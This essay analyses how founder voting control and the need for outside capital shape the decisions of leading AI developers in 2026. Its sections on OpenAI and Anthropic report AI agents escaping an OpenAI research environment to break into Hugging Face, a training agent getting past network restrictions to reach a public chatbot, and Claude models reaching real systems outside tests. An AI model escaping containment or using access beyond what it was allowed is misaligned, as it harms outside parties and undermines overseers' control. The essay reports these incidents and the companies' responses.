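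Investors who are excited about a company may both pay a high price and accept fewer votes, so the initial premium may not be a reward for patience.

Kim and Michaely followed 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. As these companies aged, their profit margins, labour productivity and innovation declined relative to those of ordinary companies, and they responded less to investment opportunities. That looks more like complacency than patience. When mature companies announced that they would give all shares equal votes, their share prices rose by 4.4 percent, while similar announcements by young companies had no effect.

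Other studies found less favorable results for young companies. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter found that dual-class companies that listed in the 1990s already traded at lower prices relative to earnings than single-class companies at their IPO. Masulis, Wang and Xie found that the more insiders' votes exceeded their ownership, the more chief executives were paid and the worse their acquisitions were for shareholders.

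Many dual-class companies in the 1990s were family firms, media businesses or divisions sold off by a parent company, whereas recent ones are mostly technology companies run by their founders. Researchers can't assign voting rights at random, and companies that choose dual-class shares differ from others in many ways, so the effect of the shares is hard to isolate. Adams and Ferreira conclude that the evidence on whether dual-class shares raise or lower a company's value is still inconclusive.

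### Why share returns do not measure patience

Investors who buy dual-class shares do not seem to do badly. Smart and colleagues found no unusually poor returns after the IPO, and Gompers, Ishii and Metrick found no reliable difference in returns from 1995 to 2002. Adams and Ferreira cite a more recent study of large American companies in which investors in family-controlled dual-class companies earned about 2.5 percentage points more a year than investors in ordinary companies without a controlling family.

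But returns depend on the price investors paid. Suppose everyone expects a patient founder to double a company's profits within ten years. Investors will bid up the shares at once, and if the founder succeeds, later buyers will earn only an ordinary return. Shares in a careless founder's company might be so cheap that buyers earn high returns even though the company does badly. High returns can also compensate investors for the risk that a controlling family will take advantage of them, which is how the study of family companies explains its result.

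A founder can also earn high returns by moving fast. If a company releases an unfinished product and captures the market before its rivals do, its shares may do very well.

### Should special votes expire?

If the benefits of founder control fade, one answer is to end special votes after a fixed time. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017) argued for this in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, suggesting a period such as ten or fifteen years that shareholders independent of the founder could vote to extend. Cremers and colleagues support a time limit but would not end the special votes before the seventh year.

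Few companies give up special votes voluntarily. In Cremers and colleagues' sample, about 18 percent did so within nine years of listing. Kim and Michaely found that two-thirds of companies had a rule for ending special votes, but it usually applied only if the controlling shareholder sold or transferred shares. Founders can avoid triggering such a rule by keeping their shares. They are also less likely than other controlling shareholders to accept a time limit on special votes when the company lists.

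Belgium went further and abolished dual-class shares in 1934. A study that Adams and Ferreira describe found that share prices rose at companies that had adopted the structure later, mostly after listing, and fell slightly at companies founded with it. This fits the idea that special votes are more useful early in a company's life. But the result is only suggestive, because the effect of a law that applies to many companies at once is hard to isolate.

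Opponents of restrictions argue that founders who cannot keep control may raise less money from the public. Some theorists also argue that special votes can make it easier to replace a founder. A buyer needs fewer shares to take control of a dual-class company, so a founder who knows more about the business is less able to hold out for a high price. This makes replacement easier only if the founder is willing to sell.

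A fixed date could also bring back the pressure that special votes were meant to remove. In the two years before the deadline, a founder would have the same reason to produce quick results as any other manager facing a vote. Chemmanur and Jiao have proposed reducing special votes only at companies that keep performing badly, but founders would then have to worry about short-term performance from the start. Tying the votes to the founder's remaining stake would address the problem that Cremers and colleagues found more directly, though founders could still get around the rule by keeping just enough shares.

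### What carries over to AI developers

The survey of finance executives is probably the most relevant to AI companies that lose money, because it suggests that technology companies and unprofitable companies are the most willing to put off worthwhile projects. The IPO studies suggest that a newly listed AI developer could lose some of its most inventive researchers and buy more technology from outside. We can't infer from either result how long the developer would test a model before release.

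AI developers also need far more money than most of these companies did. Only about a quarter of the companies in Graham and colleagues' survey had yearly sales of at least $5 billion, and Anthropic's contract with Microsoft alone costs more than that a year on average. SpaceX raised more than $85 billion in its June 2026 IPO.

Expensive computing may also make it harder for founders to keep control. According to Adams and Ferreira, Aggarwal and colleagues studied what happened after 2006, when cloud services let software companies rent computers instead of buying them. These companies needed less capital and became much more likely to go public with their founders in control. Among venture-funded companies, those that had raised more rounds tended to have less founder control. Frontier AI has made computing a huge expense again, so there are few precedents for founders keeping control while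 raising tens of billions of dollars.

The timescales also differ. Bernstein measured patents over five years, and the premium on young dual-class companies lasted about six. An AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. A founder in a slower industry could spend two years improving a product and still find customers for it, but an AI founder who did the same might lose them to a rival's newer model.

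## Who controls the leading AI developers, and which of them need new money?

Most of the six leading American AI developers have secure control but not secure funding. Founders hold a majority of the shareholder votes at Anthropic, Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, and each of these four companies sold more than $80 billion of stock in 2026 or announced plans to. OpenAI, which a non-profit controls, is also raising money. Microsoft, which has no controlling founder, is the only one of the six that has not sought money from new shareholders.

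### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, lists five classes of stock. Class A, the only one the public can buy, carries one vote a share and a claim on profits. Class N carries the same claim but no votes, and it generally becomes Class A if its holder sells to an unrelated buyer. Class E goes to employees other than the co-founders and carries votes on only a few matters. Class F is the founders' special share, and Class T is the trust's.

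Class F gives the founders a fixed 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to cast those votes, Lichtenberg explains, the votes follow the split among Class A holders, who could then decide the outcome. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has included fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. Dina (2026) reports in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that each founder can also name successors in order of preference. Those names are confidential, so other shareholders may not know who could one day have a say over the share.

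The founders gained this majority only with the IPO. Anthropic was still asking its shareholders to approve the plan in September, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Researchers can compare Anthropic's testing and launches before and after the IPO, but the company also raised more than $100 billion that week, so the effects of voting control and new money will be hard to separate.

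The trust fills a majority of the board seats, so Class F does not elect the whole board. The trust's Class T share has no expiry date. The trust has room for five trustees and currently has four: the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors, with no equity in the company. They have no shares to sell at today's price, so the reason for hurrying in Stein's model does not apply to them.

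The trustees choose directors, but the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss magazine Bilanz, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. Both can be true if the trust acts through the directors it chooses. Under the rules before the IPO, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) presumes that this notice gives the trust's directors time to block such actions.

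An empty seat can weaken the trust considerably. In early October the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four had been vacant since a director resigned in May. That left three trust directors and three others: Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and a director elected by holders of preferred shares. The trust's directors needed a vote from one of the other three to be sure of a majority, and loops notes that the chief executive normally broke ties.

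Dario Amodei therefore has little to fear from public shareholders, but the trust-chosen directors could dismiss him. The founders' 50.1 percent would not help him without the employees' support, because Class F holders have no say over those directors.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms once Class F is gone. Only one group will face election each year, so a hostile buyer would need years to replace the board even without the trust's protection.

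### Anthropic's cash

Anthropic has raised far more than it has spent. Mowshowitz calculates that it had taken in $141 billion from investors by the time of the prospectus and still had $131 billion. Its reported loss of about $80 billion came from an accounting rule and took no cash out of the company. Investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and as the shares became more valuable, Anthropic had to record the notes as a bigger liability.

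Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs fell from 160 percent of revenue in 2025 to 55 percent in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

On 18 November Anthropic priced its IPO at $83 a share. The offering initially consisted of 980 million shares worth $81.3 billion, a small portion of them sold by existing owners. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which raised the total to $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of that before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It also sold $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

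Adding these sums to the earlier $131 billion gives Anthropic roughly $249 billion, not counting fees or anything it has earned or spent since.

### How much has Anthropic promised to spend?

Reports of Anthropic's commitments range from $276 billion to $901 billion, mostly because they count different contracts.

The lowest figure covers Anthropic's commitments to three cloud providers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic pays only as the providers deliver the capacity, so a late data centre would also delay payment.

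*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) puts future compute and infrastructure leases at $417 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) adds between $125 billion and $150 billion to that figure for capacity that begins between 2028 and 2031, bringing the total to between $542 billion and $567 billion.

Forlini dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, but Global Data Center Hub counts only about $105 billion in purchase commitments and unstarted leases for Anthropic at that point. Six months later, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and after June it signed or amended agreements worth about $245 billion more. These add up to about $832 billion, close to Mowshowitz's estimate of roughly $800 billion. The sum is only a rough guide because some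 of the categories overlap, and the $417 billion probably covers only some of the contracts.

Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November gives the best total, because the company calculated it itself. The total is $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this in the year from October 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. The rest extends to 2045.

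Anthropic looks able to afford the first year. Its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year without further growth. That would pay for nearly all of the first year's commitments but not staff and other costs, which its cash could cover for some time. By the end of 2030, however, Anthropic would need around $200 billion beyond its present cash just to meet its commitments, and that money would have to come from customers or new investors.

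Anthropic can probably avoid another large share sale for a few years if its customers stay. But its bills are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Amodei has described the same risk. He said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a rate it expects to beat about nine times in ten.

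### OpenAI's foundation

Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation has been able to appoint every director of the business and remove any of them. It owned only about 26 percent of the business at the time, slightly less than Microsoft.

Sam Altman runs OpenAI day to day and sits on its board, but the reorganisation gave him no special votes, so he could not outvote the other directors if they decided to replace him. He does not have the final say over launches either, because a safety committee of the Foundation can halt a model's release.

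The Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and at the time of the reorganisation nearly all of them also sat on the company's board. Much the same small group therefore supervised Altman through both boards. How well this arrangement protects him depends on the opinions of a few people.

The Foundation's control does not reduce OpenAI's need for money. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, close to half of it on payments to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In December 2026 the company was still completing a funding round and had postponed its IPO.

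### Alphabet's $80 billion

Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold just over half of its votes, mostly through Class B shares with ten votes each. Their control protects the company's strategy from outside investors, but neither of them runs the company. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, has no comparable voting power, so his position is secure only as long as Page and Brin are content with him.

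On 1 June 2026 Alphabet (2026) announced a plan to sell $80 billion of shares. The Next Web's *Alphabet to raise $80bn in equity to fund its AI spending* lists the plan's three parts. Public offerings would bring in $30 billion, half of it from preferred shares that later convert into ordinary stock. Alphabet would sell another $40 billion of shares gradually at market prices, and Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's investment company, would buy $10 billion directly. Two days later Alphabet raised the total to $84.75 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (2026).

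Berkshire paid $351.81 for each voting share and $348.20 for each non-voting share, a difference of about 1 percent. The vote is worth little because two other people already hold a majority of the votes.

Alphabet wanted less new money for AI than the $80 billion headline figure suggests. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* puts the real figure for investors at $50 billion, because about $30 billion of the gradual sales would only change how the company pays the taxes on its employees' shares. But Alphabet had also borrowed more than $85 billion over the previous year.

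Alphabet, one of the world's most profitable companies, was selling shares to outside investors by choice, not to cover losses. It said that customers wanted more AI capacity than it could supply, and it wanted to build data centres faster than its profits allowed.

### Meta's non-voting shares

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, controls the company with about three-fifths of the votes, though he owns only roughly an eighth of it. The directors could dismiss him, but he could then elect new directors who would bring him back.

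In the third quarter of 2026, Meta spent $2.12 billion more than its businesses brought in, after a surplus of $10.63 billion a year earlier. This was its first negative free cash flow in more than a decade, according to KSL's *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion*. At the end of September, Meta had $82.45 billion in cash and securities and almost as much long-term debt. It had also committed to about $825 billion in future spending, ten times its cash and securities, although not all of that is for AI.

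In October Meta announced plans to raise up to $95 billion. About $35 billion would come from common and preferred stock, and the other $60 billion from a new class of non-voting shares, according to Hoffman (2026), in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*. Meta will start selling the non-voting shares only after the new class begins trading, which it expects in early 2027, and it has not settled the terms.

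The non-voting shares preserve Zuckerberg's control but dilute his ownership, and the dilution will be greater if investors think badly of Meta's AI models when the sales begin. He therefore has a financial reason to release something impressive by then.

### SpaceX and its rival's money

Elon Musk runs SpaceX and controls a majority of its votes through shares that carry ten votes each. The company raised more than $85 billion in its June 2026 IPO to fund its rockets and satellites as well as AI.

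Four months later, SpaceX arranged to lease AI chips and servers from an affiliate of Apollo, an investment firm. The affiliate will buy the equipment, and SpaceX will make lease payments of about $40 billion, KSL reports. The lease does not reduce Musk's votes or ownership, but it commits SpaceX to regular payments even if the chips turn out to be less useful than he hoped.

SpaceX also earns money from a competitor, Anthropic, which signed deals between May and October 2026 for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's computing capacity through 2029, according to Forlini. If Anthropic uses all of it, SpaceX will receive more from these deals than it raised in its IPO. The deals make Musk less dependent on investors but more dependent on Anthropic's success.

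### Microsoft without a founder

Microsoft has one class of ordinary shares with one vote each, and no shareholder holds close to a majority. Satya Nadella therefore has the least formal protection of the six chief executives against a revolt by ordinary investors.

He also has the least need to ask them for money. Microsoft was still returning cash to shareholders in the quarter to September 2026, while Alphabet was selling new stock. Microsoft could do this partly because other developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, help pay for its data centres. It can profit from the race between AI developers even when its own models do not lead.

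### What votes cannot control

A founder with a majority of the votes can choose the directors but still depends on suppliers for chips. Anthropic buys computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it, own part of it and use its models. According to Forlini, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these companies might supply computing capacity to their own AI products first, or learn about its plans from the capacity it orders.

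All seven buyers of Anthropic's Class N shares in November were cloud providers or companies in the chip business. The shares carry no votes, but a company that decides who gets scarce chips may have influence without them. In October, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, which design AI chips, also expressed interest in buying up to $5 billion of Meta's stock.

Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence by leasing chips directly and placing them in data centres that partners run for it. That gives it more control over its computing but ties it to other companies for longer. According to Global Data Center Hub, its equipment leases with Broadcom last five years, while some of its power and data-centre contracts last twenty. Anthropic could still be paying for a gas-fired power station after replacing its chips several times.

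Lenders and landlords do not vote on strategy either, but they can refuse to finance the next project. A founder who spent an extra year on testing would still have to pay them during that year.

Employees can put pressure on leaders faster than any of these groups. Altman quickly returned to OpenAI in 2023 after more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but the departures would have left the company with hardly any staff. The threat worked because Microsoft had offered the employees jobs and had the computers they would need to continue their work.

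Staff could push a company to release sooner or to wait. Researchers who worry about safety might leave if their founder rushed a release, while others might leave for a rival if their company kept its best work unreleased. Meta has said it created its new shares partly to retain talented people, so even Zuckerberg has to keep his employees happy.

### The position in December 2026

The table also includes three smaller developers, which publish few accounts.

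| | Who appoints the directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Cash and latest spending | Compute commitments | Last outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | The trust appoints a majority, the founders the rest | The board, through its trust-appointed majority | About $249 billion after the IPO, before fees; $5.6 billion spent on compute in the second quarter | $900.9 billion in total, mostly compute | $117.6 billion from the IPO and private sale, November 2026 |
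| **OpenAI** | The OpenAI Foundation | The board, which the Foundation can replace | Spent $34 billion in 2025, with $13 billion of revenue | Spending target of $856 billion | Funding round unfinished |
| **Alphabet** | Shareholders; Page and Brin have most votes | The board, which Page and Brin can replace | $51.4 billion invested in the third quarter, with $42.3 billion of operating cash | Owed at least $121.3 billion by Anthropic | $12.4 billion of shares and $28.7 billion of notes, third quarter of 2026 |
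| **Meta** | Shareholders; Zuckerberg has most votes | Nobody without Zuckerberg's consent, in practice | $82.45 billion in cash and securities; $135–145 billion of investment planned for 2026 | About $825 billion, including other spending | Up to $95 billion of shares announced, October 2026 |
| **SpaceX** | Shareholders; Musk has most votes | Nobody without Musk's consent, in practice | IPO money, less spending since June | About $40 billion for leased chips | More than $85 billion from the IPO, June 2026, and the chip lease in October |
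| **Microsoft** | Shareholders, with one vote a share | The board, which shareholders can replace | Positive free cash flow; $10.2 billion returned to shareholders in the September quarter | Owed at least $44.9 billion by Anthropic | No new shares sold for AI |
| **DeepSeek** (Chinese developer) | Liang Wenfeng, its founder, has control | Nobody without Liang's consent, in practice | Not published | Not published | Started with money from Liang's hedge fund |
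| **Safe Superintelligence** (research company led by Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI) | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | At least $3 billion from investors since 2024 |
| **Midjourney** | David Holz, its founder, has control | Nobody without Holz's consent, in practice | Profitable; accounts not published | Not published | None |

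## How has the need for capital shaped OpenAI and Anthropic?

The need for capital explains OpenAI's changes of legal structure very well. OpenAI gave it as the reason at the time, and one investor set a restructuring deadline as a condition of its funding. It explains the company's release and training decisions less well, since OpenAI twice stopped training some of its strongest models in 2026 while it was preparing to sell shares or looking for investors. Anthropic's leaders have said publicly that training costs pushed the company towards its IPO, but the evidence that the need for money changed its release dates is mostly based on timing.

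### From donors to investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its backers pledged $1 billion, but donations came to only about $130 million. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and any profit beyond that belonged to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

In its announcement, OpenAI said it expected to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff and wanted a structure that would let it raise the money. The founders had discussed a for-profit company since 2017, according to emails that OpenAI published during its legal dispute with Elon Musk. Musk wrote in 2018 that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget it.

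The change's effect on OpenAI's pace is harder to establish. In February 2019, just before the change, OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 because it feared misuse. It published the full version in November, after Microsoft's investment, but it also said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse in the meantime. When OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, it described commercial products as one way to secure enough funding. OpenAI therefore sold its models partly to raise money, though nothing it published connects a particular launch date to a funding round.

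### The dismissal of Sam Altman

When the non-profit's directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, they said he had not been consistently candid with them. There is no public evidence that a funding dispute caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, so the board's lack of control over releases was at least part of the background.

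Money had much more to do with Altman's return than with his dismissal. Time describes five days of pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's own staff, who held valuable equity. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in return for a share of future profits, which the directors had no duty to increase. But the dismissal threatened OpenAI's valuation of more than $80 billion, and almost all the staff were ready to leave. Two of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman resigned.

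The staff may have acted out of loyalty to Altman as well as concern for their shares. Either way, the directors lost to people with no legal control over the company, even though their own legal control was complete. A board can struggle to enforce its decisions when it depends on outsiders for money and computing power.

The crisis may also have made OpenAI more commercial. Time reports that the company began to assemble a board better suited to a fast-growing business. Six months later Jan Leike, who had led safety work, resigned and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". But he was describing a trend of several years, so it can't be attributed to the new board.

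### The 2025 restructuring

By 2024, OpenAI's limit on investors' profits was making it harder to raise more money. Davis and Robison (2024) relayed a report that Altman had told staff the company's structure would probably change the following year, and that it would move away from non-profit control. That December, OpenAI wrote that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors at this scale wanted conventional equity.

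Investors also set deadlines. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but disclosed that the total would fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October. This is the clearest case in either company's history of money driving a decision, because the contract tied a specific sum to a deadline.

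The investors got ordinary shares without a cap on profits, but the non-profit kept control of OpenAI. The company had decided in May 2025 to keep non-profit control after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The need for capital forced OpenAI to change who would receive its profits, but public officials limited how far it could change who chose the directors.

### A "code red" over ChatGPT

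In early December 2025, two weeks after Google released its Gemini 3 model, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He wanted them to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable and better at adapting to individual users. To free people for this, OpenAI would delay its plans for advertising, for shopping and health agents, and for a personal assistant called Pulse.

This was product refinement by a company that lacked both secure funding and a leader nobody could remove. Postponing advertising also delayed revenue. The simple argument that patience comes from secure funding and control would not lead us to expect either choice.

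But OpenAI also rushed to release a new model, GPT-5.2, in response to the same competitor that had led it to refine its product. The model came out ten days after the memo, and The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled employees who asked for more time to improve it.

As reported in newspapers, the memo was about competition rather than fundraising. Money was probably also a concern, since ChatGPT subscriptions brought in much of OpenAI's revenue and Altman had recently put the company's computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. This is an inference from the timing, and a profitable company whose founder couldn't be removed might also have reacted strongly to losing users to Google.

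### Preparing to list in 2026

OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, but some observers doubted that it would list its shares that year. In *OpenAI*, an April note for the research firm PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) called the listing timetable the "first casualty" of the company's spending obligations. In May, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* cited a report that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, wanted to wait until 2027, while Altman wanted to list in the last quarter of 2026.

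OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June. It announced the filing because "we expect it to leak", Fortune reports, and said it had not decided on timing. Altman told employees to expect an IPO "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). The news site tokenfeed reports that Altman also told staff OpenAI might delay because progress on AI that improves itself might change the world in surprising ways, and it could be better to be a private company while that happened.

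Later that month the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. SpaceX's shares had risen sharply after its IPO and then fallen, which made a high price for OpenAI less certain. In July, PitchBook (2026) described OpenAI's managers as choosing between a $1 trillion valuation in 2027 and a lower one immediately. It also noted that a 2026 listing would invite comparison between OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's first profit.

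Waiting was expensive for OpenAI, which projected that its operations would use $63 billion in cash in 2027. PitchBook expected the company to use about $110 billion in 2028, including investment spending.

### Two pauses in training

In July, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI research environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have hacking abilities at the "Critical" level, the highest in its safety rules. It slowed work on Astra until it had better safeguards, possibly delaying the launch. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing one of its models over cybersecurity.

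OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for successful attempts, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned run was still on hold. New systems for monitoring models at work used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work itself. OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no dollar figure. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not pass the cost of the monitoring on to customers.

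The delay to Astra was short. On 10 September, 34 days after the decision to slow down, OpenAI unveiled a version of ChatGPT for banks that ran on GPT-6 Astra. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, mentions the launch alongside Friar's announcement that revenue from business customers grew 32 percent between June and July.

Ten days later, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any internal work in which they used tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the incident, according to *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技.

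OpenAI abandoned the affected run and planned to start a new one with more safety training. The pause slowed the development of future models. OpenAI kept selling ChatGPT and access to its current models throughout, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

### Was safety the reason for delaying the IPO?

Between the two pauses, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. He told Fortune in an interview on 11 September that, "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". He wanted to work on safety with other companies and governments first, and was "happy to be able to do that as a private company" (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

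There is some reason to believe Altman. He had raised the same idea with staff in June, before the Hugging Face break-in. Three days before the interview, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the whole industry would slow down. Altman also gave a plausible account of what a listing might prevent. He told Fortune that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

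The evidence for the financial explanation is older and more specific. The reported argument between Altman and Friar, the fall in SpaceX's shares and the New York Times report all came before the July break-in. On 19 August Friar told staff that OpenAI would list in 2027 "or sooner" and called the IPO "another fundraise". She also said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*. The article also reports that OpenAI had earlier signalled it might wait for a higher price.

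Friar's "or sooner" left a 2026 listing possible, but Altman ruled it out in his interview. OpenAI was already moving towards 2027 for other reasons, and safety concerns may have settled the decision. The two explanations overlap, because a company that has just lost control of its own agents would probably have to sell its shares at a lower price.

Staying private did not free OpenAI from investors, either. Five days after the interview, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that investors were offering to buy shares at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. If Altman was worried that investors would push for speed, a private round would help only if private investors were more patient or had less influence than public shareholders. Public shareholders could not have dismissed him as long as the OpenAI Foundation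 kept appointing every director, but a listing would have forced OpenAI to publish quarterly results.

Anthropic decided to list that November, although it faced the same public alarm about AI as OpenAI and had found security failures of its own. The alarm therefore did not make an IPO impossible, which counts against the strongest version of Altman's explanation. Altman may have judged the risk differently, but something about OpenAI's finances or its leaders' preferences must also have mattered.

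### Investors hold back

In September OpenAI began seeking $30 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more. By late October it had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue were leading the round. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that people close to the deal called it an "opportunistic" bridge to the IPO, which implies that OpenAI was raising money because it could.

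OpenAI then could not raise as much as it wanted. Some investors reduced their commitments at a deadline on 30 October, and the company cut its target to $20 billion. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) notes that AI-related shares fell sharply the same day. *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a report that the company had raised less than half of its original target.

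By December, OpenAI had secured about $11 billion and given investors more time to commit. One financial adviser said that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors and that no wealthy client had shown interest (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*).

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) narrowed the timing to the first half of that year.

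Even the full $20 billion would cover less than four months of the operating cash OpenAI expects to use in 2027, so the round matters more as a sign of what investors will pay than for the money itself. OpenAI can wait for a better price only while the money it has already raised lasts. If investors are still reluctant in 2027, its managers will have a stronger reason to show them something new before the IPO.

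### Why would a company short of capital pause?

OpenAI needs outside money and its chief executive can be dismissed, so the theory of short-termism predicts that it will hurry more than the other large developers. OpenAI's two pauses are evidence against a strict version of that theory. The August pause is a weak test, because OpenAI had raised $122 billion five months earlier. In September, OpenAI paused and told the public within days, even though it was asking investors for $30 billion and some were already offering less than it wanted.

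Investors would have found it hard to see most of what OpenAI lost by pausing for 11 days. Customers kept paying for ChatGPT, and nobody outside the company could tell how much progress it had lost. But it was public knowledge that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. A second serious break-in might have driven away business customers and brought in regulators, so a chief executive who cared only about the next share sale might also have paused.

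OpenAI's public disclosure that the new monitoring took 20 percent extra computing power may also have helped. In Stein's model, managers cut the investments that investors cannot observe. The disclosure gave investors less reason to mistake the expense for inefficiency.

OpenAI's safety rules also limited its choices. It had promised to slow down if a model reached a dangerous level of hacking ability, and breaking that promise so soon after the Hugging Face incident would have been embarrassing. Control by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation may have made the decision to pause easier, but OpenAI's August account of the pause describes technical findings and safety rules and doesn't mention the Foundation.

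The pauses may still have been sincere, but they look more like a response to an emergency than the long, voluntary refinement that secure funding is supposed to allow. The large training run that OpenAI still had on hold in August is better evidence of patience, because it offered the company a stronger model and no customer was asking for the delay. The episode doesn't show whether a richer OpenAI would have kept that run on hold longer or resumed it just as quickly.

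Anthropic only partly fits the prediction that companies hurry before a share sale. It was about to sell shares in August when it said that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web, even though it had plenty of cash and its founders already had more protection than Altman. But that summer it also reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which Claude models had reached real systems outside the test. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and pausing non-essential training. Taking engineers away from products just before an IPO suggests that the company cared about more than impressing investors.

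### Anthropic keeps its first chatbot back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and chose to use it for safety research instead of selling it. The company had just raised $580 million, mostly from people connected with the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Time reports that those investors received non-voting shares. Anthropic therefore had new funding and little risk of interference from the investors who provided it, which are close to the conditions under which a founder should find it easiest to wait.

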